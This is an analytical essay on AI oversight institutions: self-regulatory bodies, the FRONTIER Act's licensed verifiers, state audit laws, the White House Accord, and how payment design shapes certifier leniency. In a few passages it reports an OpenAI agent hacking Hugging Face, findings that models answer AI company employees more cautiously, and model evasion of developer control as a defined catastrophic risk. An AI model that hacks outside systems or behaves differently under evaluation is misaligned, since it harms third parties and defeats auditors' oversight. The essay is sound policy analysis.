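A regulator is captured when it serves the companies it regulates instead of the public. FINRA has more than 3,200 members, according to Hoefer in the Washington Examiner, but an AI SRO might have a dozen at most, and a small group can agree on a common position more easily. Thomas replies that the public and the supervisor could watch a dozen companies more closely than thousands. Each company would also want the SRO to inspect its rivals, so complaints are likely when one company breaks a rule. But members would have little reason to object to a rule that was too lenient on all of them.

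Existing companies could also write rules that keep newcomers out. In the April article, Thomas considers this a small risk because training a frontier model already costs billions of dollars, far more than following the rules would. This argument is convincing for now, but as computing gets cheaper, smaller companies will reach the 10^26 threshold, and the cost of compliance will matter more to them.

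A majority of independent governors may not be enough protection. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) that public members can acquire conflicts of interest and lose sight of public priorities over time. Someone from the industry can also chair the board, as at FINRA, where the chairman, Scott Curtis, is chief operating officer of the brokerage group Raymond James Financial (FINRA, 2026). Nguyen and colleagues would instead divide the work. Funders outside the industry would pay for writing the standards, AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, and public-interest institutions would evaluate the models.

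Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring brokerage firms over investors. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, said its fines were so low that some large firms found it cheaper to pay them than to follow the rules. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", but labelled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting identified at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. SLCG is not a disinterested critic, because it advises law firms involved in securities cases, but the gap between its count and FINRA's is still large.

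FINRA's new disciplinary actions fell by 14.4% in 2025, according to FinTech Global's *FINRA loosens grip as deregulation push accelerates*. The drop alone is weak evidence of leniency, because brokers may have broken fewer rules.

Thomas argues that a new SRO could learn from FINRA's failures. After a price-fixing scandal in 1994, the SEC required more public representation on the board, and after Bernie Madoff's fraud, FINRA set up an office for whistleblowers. Thomas adds that the SEC has repeatedly compared self-regulation with the alternatives and concluded that its benefits outweigh its weaknesses. However, both reforms came after the damage. That is less reassuring for AI, because Thomas argues for regulating it on the grounds that some harms would be irreversible.

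Hoefer would make any compulsory scheme expire after five years unless Congress renewed it. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, accepts a narrow role for self-regulatory organisations but does not accept them as a replacement for public oversight.

### Antitrust law and the supervisor's expertise

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so AI companies that agreed to delay their models could look like a cartel limiting supply, even if their motive was safety. FINRA's members can coordinate on standards of conduct because Congress has written self-regulation into law, and Thomas wants a similar exception for AI safety. Until Congress acts, the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which Thomas says could exempt the companies from antitrust liability.

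A body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic set up without the government would have to be more careful. Its members could probably agree on common tests at low risk, but agreeing to hold back products would be riskier, so a purely private body would have difficulty arranging the coordinated slowdown that Hassabis has in mind.

If the body is supervised, its supervisor must be able to tell a strict test from a lenient one. The SEC has more experience with SROs than any other agency, but Thomas points out that it lacks the technical experts and secure facilities to evaluate models for cyber or biological threats. Thomas would build the supervisor from part of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that already tests some models before release. The center has the right expertise, but its position is insecure. Kahn reports that its director resigned in July after about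 three months, and that the center is believed to have lost influence in disputes within the administration.

### The constitutional objection

The US Constitution limits how far Congress can hand government power to private bodies. Frazier explains that courts have let such bodies help regulate as long as public officials keep the final authority. In 2024 a federal appeals court issued a preliminary ruling on FINRA's attempt to expel Alpine Securities. Expelling the firm could have put it out of business. The court found that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the case. FINRA then changed its rules, and in April 2026 a district court rejected Alpine's broader challenge, according to Hoefer's Washington Examiner article.

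An AI SRO that could block a model's release would have similar power over companies. Closer supervision would help it survive a challenge, but Frazier points out that every added approval and appeal reduces the speed that makes self-regulation attractive. Thomas's proposals moved towards closer supervision. The April proposal suggested that updates to test benchmarks could take effect immediately, while the July design requires the supervisor to approve every new rule first. If a benchmark update counted as a new rule, the SRO might struggle to keep its tests current.

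Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, raises a constitutional objection that more supervision would not resolve. The Constitution's Appointments Clause sets out how officials who exercise executive power must be appointed, for example through Senate confirmation. FINRA's rule-writers and examiners were not appointed this way. In Morgan's view, the president must also be able to remove such officials. Morgan's employer, the Washington Legal Foundation, has argued in a court brief that FINRA itself is unconstitutional.

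Morgan's argument conflicts with Thomas's July design, which relies on a private board, which the president cannot dismiss, to protect AI regulation from party politics. If the courts accepted the argument, Congress could make the governors presidential appointees, but that would remove the protection. So far it is only an argument in a brief, and FINRA continues to operate.

Frazier proposes several smaller private bodies instead of a single powerful SRO. Each would test for different risks and answer to an agency that already works in the field. A cybersecurity body, for instance, could answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Either only the government could impose penalties or block a release, or the private bodies could do so only after a prompt government review. Frazier admits that companies might look for the most lenient body, and would set a common minimum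 standard to limit this.

Private bodies that only tested models and published the results would raise far fewer constitutional problems, and would be closer to ordinary certifiers than to FINRA. But unless a law or a buyer required their approval, a company could release a model that had failed their tests.

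## Nonprofit evaluators and licensed private verifiers

Several organisations already test leading AI models but have no power to stop a release. Many are nonprofits, and they get access through agreements with AI companies. A bill in Congress would have the government license private verifiers and require the biggest developers to hire them. Six AI companies have also promised the White House they will hire outside auditors. None of these arrangements lets a single industry body make the final decision.

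### Nonprofits that test by agreement

METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, tests what AI models can do and examines how developers control them. In 2026 it investigated an incident in which an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that METR has said it takes no funding from the leading AI companies.

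Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to work out how outsiders should audit AI companies. AVERI depends on donations and does not carry out audits itself. Readers can use its work to judge the quality of an audit, whereas they can use METR's to learn about a particular model.

Neither organisation can demand access to a model, order a company to fix a fault or delay a release. A company that dislikes a report can decline to cooperate next time, and the evaluator would then have to work from the public product. So even an evaluator that takes no fees risks losing access if its report is harsh.

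Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, proposed in September that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies. At Anthropic they would get about as much access as the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings, with some redactions. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, expects such auditors to make friends with the staff and then find it hard to criticise them. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Both were speaking to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

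Chiodo also argues that auditors need access to people more than to documents, which makes the problem harder. An auditor who talks to the engineers every day will learn the most but is also the most likely to befriend them. A company could replace its auditors every year or two, but each new team would have to learn how the company works from scratch.

### The dispute over effective altruism

Some White House officials and AI executives regard the existing evaluators as too close to the top AI companies. In 2026 critics singled out some evaluators, including individuals at METR, for their ties to the companies they would be policing and to effective altruism. This movement tries to work out how people can do the most good, and many of its members think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is the spouse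 of Paul Christiano, an AI safety specialist who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee also left to work at METR.

METR's spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials also say that the research community has always been small and that people from leading AI companies are well suited to evaluating models.

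The critics suspect that an evaluator who expects AI to cause a catastrophe might exaggerate a model's dangers, and that one with family or former colleagues at the developer might play them down. Nothing in Curi's account shows that METR made either mistake. The timing of Christiano's appointment is a good answer to the charge about that one investigation. It is a weaker answer to the general worry about people moving between evaluators and companies, because an evaluator who hopes to work for a developer later has a reason to be lenient now.

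Excluding everyone with such ties would shrink an already small field, and the replacements would have interests too. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for paying clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, complains that many existing evaluations measure only performance and omit, for example, how often a model writes insecure software. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese AI companies review each other's models. Some people consider this unlikely because the companies compete so fiercely.

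Nobody can prove that an evaluator is free of bias, so a more practical safeguard is to have a second evaluator with different sympathies repeat the most important tests. If both get the same result, it probably doesn't come from the beliefs of either. This works only if the developer gives both evaluators access, which a nonprofit can't compel.

### Who the FRONTIER Act would cover

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would make access a legal duty. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, practically the same threshold Thomas proposed for a self-regulatory organisation. Whether the heaviest duties apply depends on how much the developer earned and spent over the previous 36 months.

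A large developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. For a very large developer, the thresholds are more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. A company must meet both conditions to belong to a class, so a start-up that had spent $12 billion and had $3 billion in revenue would count as large. With the same spending and no revenue, it would belong to neither class, however capable its models were. The government could raise these thresholds by regulation, but the bill gives it no power to lower them.

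Every large developer would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire an outside auditor once a year to check whether it had followed the framework. The auditor would need proven competence but no licence. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The auditor's report would describe any material departures from the framework, assess the developer's internal controls and disclose conflicts of interest. The developer would have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

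This is a compliance audit, so a company that followed a weak framework would pass. The bill partly deals with this by having a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security set minimum requirements for the frameworks.

A very large developer would have to do all of this and also hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private verifier licensed by the government. The IVO would judge whether the framework and the company's other precautions were good enough. The test, whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, is hard to apply because a verifier can measure how much a model helps with a cyberattack but has no comparable way to measure its benefits. A generous estimate of the benefits would justify accepting more risk.

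A risk counts as "catastrophic" here only if the model could foreseeably contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in one of a few ways, such as help with making a weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or the model evading its developer's control. A diagnostic model that missed thousands of strokes, a few at a time in many hospitals, would fall outside the definition.

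### Getting and losing a licence

An organisation that wanted to become an IVO would file a plan with the Under Secretary. The plan would set out:

- the benchmarks, technologies and methods it would use to assess developers
- how it would prescribe corrections and check that developers made them
- how it would keep its methods up to date as models changed
- which subcontractors it would use
- the technical qualifications of the people doing the assessments.

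The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant had demonstrated its independence from the AI industry and that every element of the plan was adequate. Panels of experts on particular risks could advise on the decision. The government would set minimum requirements for assessments, but each applicant would propose its own methods, so two licensed verifiers could test for the same danger in different ways.

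The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if the plan proved materially misleading, if the verifier departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work, or if a change compromised the verifier's independence. Obsolete methods or a failure to meet the verifier's other duties under the bill would also be grounds for revocation.

Under the most demanding ground, a verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate protection against catastrophic risks. It could keep the licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections, which the developer had failed to make. This gives verifiers a strong reason to look for faults. It may also encourage them to pad their reports with every conceivable recommendation to protect themselves from later blame. Developers would then have trouble telling the urgent corrections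 from the rest.

### From assessment report to verifier's opinion

The IVO would report at least once every six months and could choose to report more often. Each report would describe the IVO's methods, any limits on its access, the weaknesses it had found and the corrections it recommended. A senior IVO official would sign the report and certify that the IVO was qualified and free of conflicts of interest.

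| Latest day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time |
| 14 | The developer tells the IVO in writing how it has responded or will respond to the recommended corrections |
| 21 | The IVO gives the developer a signed opinion on whether that response is adequate |
| 30 | The developer sends the government a summary of the findings, with the opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report |

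Suppose an IVO reports on 1 March that a model gives too much help with cyberattacks, and recommends a filter. By 15 March the developer replies that it will filter the public version but not the version its own staff use. The bill also covers risks from internal use, so by 22 March the IVO issues an opinion that the response is inadequate. The Under Secretary receives that opinion by 31 March.

The Under Secretary gets the original report at the same time as the developer, so the developer can't privately negotiate to have findings removed. Google's plan for a regulatory organisation would instead let companies respond before the auditors finalised their reports.

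If new information invalidated an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have to send a supplemental report within seven days rather than wait six months. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident. If the IVO concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend or restrict the model.

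The verifier could not suspend a model. Unless a catastrophe were imminent, an adverse opinion would put pressure on the developer but would not automatically stop the release. Under the bill, developers would face fines of up to $1 million a day for offences such as denying access or missing a report. Later regulations would specify when developers must make corrections, and would largely determine how much an adverse opinion matters.

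### A bill that has not reached the floor

The House referred the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology on the day it was introduced. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows no further action as of early September. By 17 September, none of the AI bills that cleared House committees over the summer had reached the floor, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Curi described a general consensus that Washington was unlikely to act soon. The bill therefore remains a proposal, though it is detailed and has sponsors from both parties.

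The sponsors also want to keep the states from each writing different rules. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes the bill as a uniform national standard for transparency, auditing and catastrophic risk reporting. If it passed, it could displace some of what the states have done in the meantime.

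### Illinois, Connecticut, Virginia and California

Illinois has gone furthest by requiring developers of frontier models to undergo an independent audit every year under its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the law also covers the auditors' access and the publication of results. Developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and update it annually. The Illinois audit resembles the FRONTIER Act's compliance audit more than that act's licensed assessments.

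Connecticut's measure is a pilot for up to five verifiers. If at least two of them assess the same system, the pilot could show whether they reach the same conclusion.

The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) required the commission to evaluate whether a framework for independent verifiers would be feasible, and to report by 1 November 2026. The commission had to consider the size of the risks, whether anyone can measure them, what other states do and what a framework would cost. It had to examine licensing, including whether the Virginia Information Technologies Agency could run the scheme, only if it recommended a framework. Transparency Coalition overstates the act by describing it as an instruction to recommend licensing legislation, since the commission was free to conclude that Virginia should do nothing.

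The study is broader than the other measures. It covers AI models and applications, and standards for preventing personal injury and property damage, with no minimum number of victims. A verifier under such a framework could assess the stroke-detection model, which the FRONTIER Act does not cover.

Transparency Coalition also counts California among the states that enacted measures in 2026. SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups on standards and procedures for verifiers. AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from selling or conducting an AI audit. The coalition is an advocacy group whose staff commented on the wording of the Illinois bill and testified on the California ones, so it has a stake in presenting the bills as important.

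### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord. It is voluntary, and *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) uses the phrase "morally binding" to describe it. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

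Each company promised four layers of control. It would monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and assign an internal team to make sure this monitoring worked. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" would assess whether the controls were operating as intended, and an independent board committee would receive the reports.

The auditor's task is therefore close to a compliance audit. If a company's controls were weak but worked as intended, the auditor would have to report that they worked as intended. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers, by contrast, would have to judge whether the controls were adequate.

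The Accord set no dates. A government task force was to oversee it. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported in October that the task force had adopted its charter. On 3 December the task force met the companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, and the White House announced deadlines. By 31 December each company was to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce how it would put its technical controls in place. By 31 January 2027 each was to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and would aim to have its board committee review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

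Awkwardly, the companies are to hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the minimum standards for the controls that the auditors will check. An auditor hired early could point out gaps in the standards, but one that helps to write them would later be assessing its own work. Stan (2026) also points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

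The larger gap, raised by Desai (2026) in *Schellman CEO*, is that the Accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope so narrow that it left out the main risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins and independent review of the assessors' work.

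Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and certified Anthropic's AI management system. Rules that favoured accredited firms would bring Schellman business and could shut out nonprofits such as METR. But the criticism is sound, because the Accord's phrase "independent external auditor or evaluator" would fit almost any firm a company chose to call independent. Desai also concedes that accreditation is appropriate only in some cases, and that assessments need technical evaluators as well as professional auditors.

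The companies have so far committed only to dates, but they could voluntarily adopt measures from the FRONTIER Act. They could hire only auditors with no financial interest in them, have the auditors disclose their conflicts and methods, and publish the reports.

### How many verifiers there are

There are no federally licensed verifiers, because the licence does not exist yet. The number of organisations that could earn one will depend on requirements that nobody has written. Krywko reports that there is no standard for a rigorous AI audit, so a list of the firms now offering audits would not show how many are qualified.

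If five developers counted as very large, licensed verifiers would write at least ten assessment reports a year, which is a manageable amount of paperwork. Finding enough experts is harder. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs $1 million a year, so if each of the five developers needed 20 such specialists, the total would be $100 million a year. That is $20 million per developer, or at most 0.6% of what a very large developer spends on AI in an average year. The developers could afford this, but the verifiers would have to recruit from the same small group of experts as the developers, and the independence rules would make some of those experts hard to use.

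Experts also disagree about methods. In August the nonprofit Transluce reported that leading models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. The differences were small on average, but the models tended to give AI company employees more cautious answers. Chiodo concludes that auditors must also sample a model's behaviour in conditions that don't resemble a test. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, doubts that random samples would reveal new problems before they cause harm.

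The FRONTIER Act allows for the shortage by not requiring very large developers to retain an IVO until at least one year after the government first licenses one with room for a client. The duty would never begin if no applicant qualified. Licensing a single small verifier would start the one-year period for every very large developer, even if it could serve only one of them. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence.

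Governments could assess models themselves instead of building a market of private assessors. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), commenting on a different framework that also relied on private assessors, observes that those assessors would have to start from scratch. It suggests that with only about five leading developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent. That argument is strong while there are so few developers, but a government team would face the same shortage of experts and would also have to compete with private salaries.

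### Whether competition raises standards

Competition could improve verification if developers, investors and the public rewarded careful work. A verifier that found a danger its rivals had missed would gain a better reputation, and others would copy its methods. Transparency Coalition compares verifiers to accounting firms, which put their names to a company's accounts, and cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's books. Andersen's collapse shows that a bad audit can ruin an auditor, but also that this risk does not always prevent bad audits.

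Competition could also lower standards, because the developer is the customer. Suppose three licensed verifiers are equally competent, but one usually asks for half as many corrections as the others. A developer that wants to release its model quickly has good reason to pick that one, and the stricter firms lose work until they relax. Frazier saw the same danger in having several private regulators. A licence sets a minimum standard, but verifiers that exceed it still face pressure to be less strict.

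The minimum standard depends on a credible threat to revoke licences, and that threat is weakest when there are few verifiers. If two IVOs served five developers and the government revoked the licence of one, the other might not have enough staff to take on its clients. The government would then have to choose between tolerating a poor verifier and leaving some developers without one. With eight or ten verifiers it could act more freely, so for enforcement at least, more competition would help.

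Subcontracting could make the market look more varied than it is. The FRONTIER Act would let an IVO pass parts of an assessment to specialists, as long as the IVO remained responsible for the whole. Small IVOs could then cover subjects such as biological weapons. But if every IVO sent its biological tests to the same laboratory, a mistake there would appear in all their reports, and developers would be choosing between IVOs that relied on the same evidence about biological risks.

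## Who chooses and pays the certifier

Under the FRONTIER Act, each very large developer would choose a licensed verifier and pay its fees. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes this as typical of state schemes such as Connecticut's pilot, and considers it a key design flaw. Other industries use the same arrangement. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired its auditor directly.

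A certifier that fails a model risks losing the customer to a more lenient rival. Lenient certifiers can also charge less, because careful testing is expensive. The Federal News Network commentary *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that rules would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

The usual safeguard is to forbid fees that depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues consider this necessary but not enough, because a certifier may still expect to lose future work or access if its report is harsh.

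### When a false pass pays

A false pass is a certificate for a model that does not meet the standard. A certifier gains from issuing one when

expected future fees > chance of exposure × loss if exposed

A certifier's financial incentive to pass a vendor's model is the fees the vendor would pay after a pass but not after a fail. If the certifier is caught passing a model that should have failed, it can lose other clients, owe damages and perhaps lose its accreditation.

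Suppose the vendor of the stroke-detection model pays its certifier $500,000 a year. The vendor would stay for four more years after a pass and leave after a fail, so a false pass is worth $2 million to the certifier. If a false pass has a 5% chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost the certifier $20 million, the expected loss is $1 million. A certifier that cared only about money would issue the certificate. The table shows the effect of changing one rule at a time.

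| Rule | Gain from a false pass | Chance of exposure | Expected loss | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor chooses and pays | $2 million | 5% | $1 million | Yes |
| Random assignment | None | 5% | $1 million | No |
| Fixed fee of $500,000 | $2 million | 5% | $1 million | Yes |
| Re-testing of one model in five | $2 million | 24% | $4.8 million | No |

Random assignment removes the gain because the certifier's next client no longer depends on its verdict. The vendor could still offer a bribe, but the bribe would have to exceed $1 million. A fixed fee has no effect by itself, since the vendor still decides who earns it. But a fixed fee combined with random assignment can ensure the certifier earns enough to do the tests properly.

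The chance of exposure is 24% only if the second laboratory always recognises a false pass. That figure is the 20% chance of a re-test plus the original 5% chance for the other 80% of models. If the laboratory recognised only a quarter of false passes, the chance of exposure would be just under 10% and the expected loss would be $1.95 million, so cheating would be profitable again.

Few certifiers are likely to make this calculation deliberately. Brundage and colleagues also warn of unconscious bias, and a certifier that depends on a client may give that client the benefit of the doubt.

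### The experiment in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in India, introduced compulsory yearly audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. The plants chose and paid their auditors. The scheme had several safeguards that people now propose for AI. The regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years and could disqualify an auditor for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

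The safeguards didn't work. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost around 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test a different system on 473 plants in the regions of Gujarat's two largest cities. They randomly placed 233 plants under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

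- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings best matched the repeat measurements earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

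The researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants under the old rules to find out how honest the old system was. Auditors at these plants had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit, while the colleges reported 59%. Most of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention.

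Under the new rules, false passes fell by 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants covered by the new rules. The improvement therefore didn't come just from better auditors joining the scheme.

About six months after the last audits, average emissions were also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules, a drop of 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Nearly all of the drop came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The likely reason is that the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations, so more honest audits gave other plants little reason to pollute less.

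The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because all the plants in the new system got all of the changes. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus mattered. Duflo and colleagues expected re-testing alone to be weak, because a reputation for leniency would still attract clients. The table above leaves out those extra clients. If one false pass brought the certifier three more vendors like the first, the gain would be $8 million, and even the 24% chance of exposure would not deter it.

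In 2015 Gujarat extended random assignment of auditors to the whole state. Software now picks each plant's auditor, so neither the regulator's staff nor the auditors can influence the choice. According to J-PAL, plants still pay for their audits, but at a fixed price. A certifier can therefore be paid by the company it tests, as long as the company can't choose the certifier or change the fee.

### How far the result carries over to AI

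Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors. The biggest obstacle to applying them to AI is re-testing. The engineering colleges that re-tested the auditors' work measured the same pollutants at the same points with the same methods. Two laboratories testing an AI model may prompt it differently or use different questions, and a vendor that has seen the first set of questions could train the model on them before the second test.

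Re-testing is easier for AI than for emissions, which vary from day to day, because a vendor can keep an exact copy of the model that the certifier tested. A second laboratory could test that copy on new scans, but chance alone would make the results differ. If the stroke model really finds 95% of strokes, and each laboratory uses 300 stroke scans, their scores could easily be 3.5 percentage points apart. With 2,000 stroke scans each, the margin would shrink to about 1.4 points. A re-test meant to catch a lenient certifier therefore needs a large set of scans.

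Re-checking a judgement about a whole company is harder still. Nobody has an instrument for measuring whether a developer's precautions against cyberattacks are adequate. A second auditor with the same access could repeat the assessment, but if the two disagreed, it might not be clear which was wrong.

Random assignment also needs enough auditors. The Gujarat study had 42 audit firms in its first year. Brundage and colleagues estimate that organisations dedicated to evaluating the safety of frontier AI employ only a few hundred people altogether, and many of these organisations specialise. Apollo Research, for instance, mainly tests for deception, and SecureBio assesses biological risks. A random draw for a biological assessment might have only one or two qualified candidates. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to get to know a client.

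The Gujarat reforms would therefore suit makers of products such as scan-reading models better than frontier developers. Certifiers can score those products against known answers, and more laboratories could learn to do this testing.

### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Most charge the borrower, but some charge investors instead.

Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid one. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Differences in the agencies' methods don't readily explain that pattern, though they could explain a constant gap. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat, because nobody assigned the agencies' clients at random.

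In a second study, Griffin and Tang examined one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans divided up for investors. The agency's internal surveillance team judged these more accurately than the ratings team, which was closer to the business side. The difference between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. This supports separating a certifier's reviewers from the staff who deal with clients, although both groups would still work for a firm that needs those clients.

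In 2008 New York's attorney general agreed with rating agencies that issuers must pay upfront. An issuer then can't withhold the fee because it dislikes the rating, but it can still choose a more lenient agency next time, so the agency's expected future fees stay the same.

Hospitals or banks that use AI models could pay the certifier, much as investors pay for some credit ratings. These customers would want to hear about faults. But if the certifier publishes its verdicts, other hospitals and banks can read them without paying. If it shows them only to subscribers, it no longer provides the public statement that certification requires.

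### A clearinghouse or a common fund

The American proposal closest to the Gujarat system is the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, pay them with fees from AI companies and assign them to the companies they audit.

The fees would be opt-in, which is the plan's main weakness. A company that expects to fail has the least reason to join, unless its customers or the government insist on an audit from the clearinghouse. The Federation of American Scientists warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, but it would still put the clearinghouse under direct government oversight. Officials who assigned auditors could favour a company they liked, though a random draw by software, as in Gujarat, would give them less opportunity to do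 so.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* would have a common fund choose and pay the assessors. An independent manager of the fund could also reduce the antitrust risk when competitors pool their money. Industry, universities and nonprofits would all have a say in which assessors count as independent. Companies could therefore still try to influence which assessors are eligible, even though they could no longer choose their own.

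Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for licensed verifiers, reports in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that Anthropic has called for pooled funding and for safeguards against developers shopping for evaluators. Even with such support, a large contributor to a voluntary fund could threaten to leave after a bad report. A compulsory levy, such as the one proposed for a self-regulatory organisation, would prevent that. Brundage and colleagues think even a small levy could pay for many more auditors, but someone would need the legal power to collect it.

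### Compulsory liability insurance

AI Frontiers instead proposes requiring developers to insure themselves against the harm their models cause. The insurer would risk its own money on its assessment of the model. If a false pass raises the chance of a $100 million claim by three percentage points, it costs the insurer $3 million on average, so the insurer has good reason to replace a lenient certifier with a strict one. A developer could still look for an undemanding insurer, but that insurer would have to pay the claims.

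Insurers can require clients to meet safety standards, charge riskier ones more, inspect them and refuse claims from those that broke the terms. The Institute for Law and AI adds that an insurer can have a stronger interest in safety than any one client. For example, making one house fire-resistant also protects its neighbours, which may not matter to the owner but does matter to a company that insures the whole street.

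In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist cite the precedent of a fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick. Insurers later helped fund Underwriters' Laboratories, which tests products. Trout and Dattani are affiliated with the AI Underwriting Company, so they have a commercial interest in AI insurance.

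The main difficulty is that insurers know too little about AI to price cover sensibly. They have few past losses to learn from, and CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* adds that they can't see which models their clients run or whether the safety controls those clients describe exist. It notes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify such controls. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley want less exposure to AI and have asked regulators for permission to limit their cover, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

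Compulsory insurance may therefore not produce good certifiers unless some already exist. An article in Fortune (2026) predicts that independent verification will come first and make an insurance market possible. The problem is smaller for a model that reads scans, because missed strokes would produce a steady flow of claims that insurers could learn from. For a catastrophe, an insurer may have no useful record, and the damage could exceed everything it owns. Beyond that point, a larger disaster costs the insurer nothing more, so its incentive to prevent one is too weak. Brundage and colleagues likewise expect insurance to work best for the everyday risks of using AI.

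Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, proposes a mutual insurer through which AI companies would help pay for each other's accidents. Each company would therefore want the others to meet the insurer's standards. The insurer could draw on its members' technical knowledge, but it would have so few members that one huge claim could exhaust the fund. Members might also prefer easy standards for everyone.

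### Evaluators that refuse payment

METR takes no money from the leading AI companies, but it depends on them for access, so it could still gain from a lenient report.

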